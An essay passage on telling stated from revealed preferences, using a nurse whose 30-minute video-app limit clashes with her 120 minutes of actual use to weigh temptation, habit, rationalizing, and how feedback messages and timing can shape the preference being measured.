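Suppose a nurse says she wants to spend no more than 30 minutes a day on a video app, but her phone records 120. A system that followed her words would lock the app after 30 minutes, while one that followed her behavior would recommend more videos. A system could instead show her the gap, with a message such as "You set a limit of 30 minutes a day. Last week you averaged 120." What she does over the next month would give some evidence about whether the limit or her behavior better reflects what she wants.

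If she cuts her use to 40 minutes, she probably meant what she said. She may have been giving in to temptation, or she may not have known how long she was spending. Asking her to guess before she saw the figure would help show which. If she guessed 45 minutes, she had misjudged her use, and an accurate count may be enough. If she guessed two hours, she already knew, and a limit she sets in advance may help more than another report.

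If she raises the limit to two hours, she may never have held the original goal. Thirty minutes might have been the figure the app suggested, in which case her stated limit was a passive choice too. Or she may have thought about it and decided that silly videos are a good way to relax after a night shift. But she could be rationalizing. If she is still content with the new limit a month later, and wouldn't think less of a colleague who did the same, rationalizing is less likely.

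If she keeps the limit at 30 minutes and goes on watching for 120, habit is a likely explanation. She may open the app whenever she sits down on the bus, without deciding to. Moving it off her home screen would be an easy way to test this. If her use falls and she doesn't miss the app, habit was probably the main cause. If she goes looking for it every time, she is more likely to be struggling with temptation. She may also never have read the message, or 30 minutes may be an ideal she doesn't mind falling short of.

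In the two-self model, her reflective self would open the app only if the videos she wants were worth the time she also spends on the ones she doesn't. If each video lasts one minute and she watches 30 she wants and 90 she doesn't, each wanted minute must be worth at least four times as much as a minute spent on anything else. Few videos are that good, so if she really wants only 30 minutes, she probably underestimates how long she will stay each time she opens the app.

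This test has a serious weakness, because feedback can create the preference it seems to uncover. The nurse may not have minded her two hours until a message presented them as a failure. The Cardiff students changed how they ranked their values within one session after seeing made-up rankings. A real number about the nurse's own life could be more persuasive. If she then cuts her use, she may be living by her own standard or adopting the one implied by the message. A message reading "You relaxed with videos for two hours a day" might have led her to raise the limit instead.

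She may also want to look good. She might watch less because she knows the app is tracking her, or switch to videos on her laptop, which it doesn't track. If a researcher asks, she can easily say "I'm trying to cut down", much as the people choosing between emails could easily blame deadlines. And if the system sent its message after an unusually bad week, her use would probably have fallen anyway.

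The system could check some of this by wording the message differently in different weeks, asking the nurse in private, and then stopping the messages to see whether the change lasts. It could also suggest that she try a week at 30 minutes before deciding. *Does choice change preferences?* describes research on "preference discovery", the idea that people don't know their tastes until they learn them from experience. The nurse may not know whether she would miss the other 90 minutes until she has gone without them.

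The limit she chooses could also depend on when she chooses it. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose a snack for the following week and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The nurse might choose a 30-minute limit on a Sunday morning but a two-hour limit after a night shift. If she chooses the same limit both times, there is a better reason for the system to apply it. If her choices differ, it could show her both and leave the limit unchanged until she decides.
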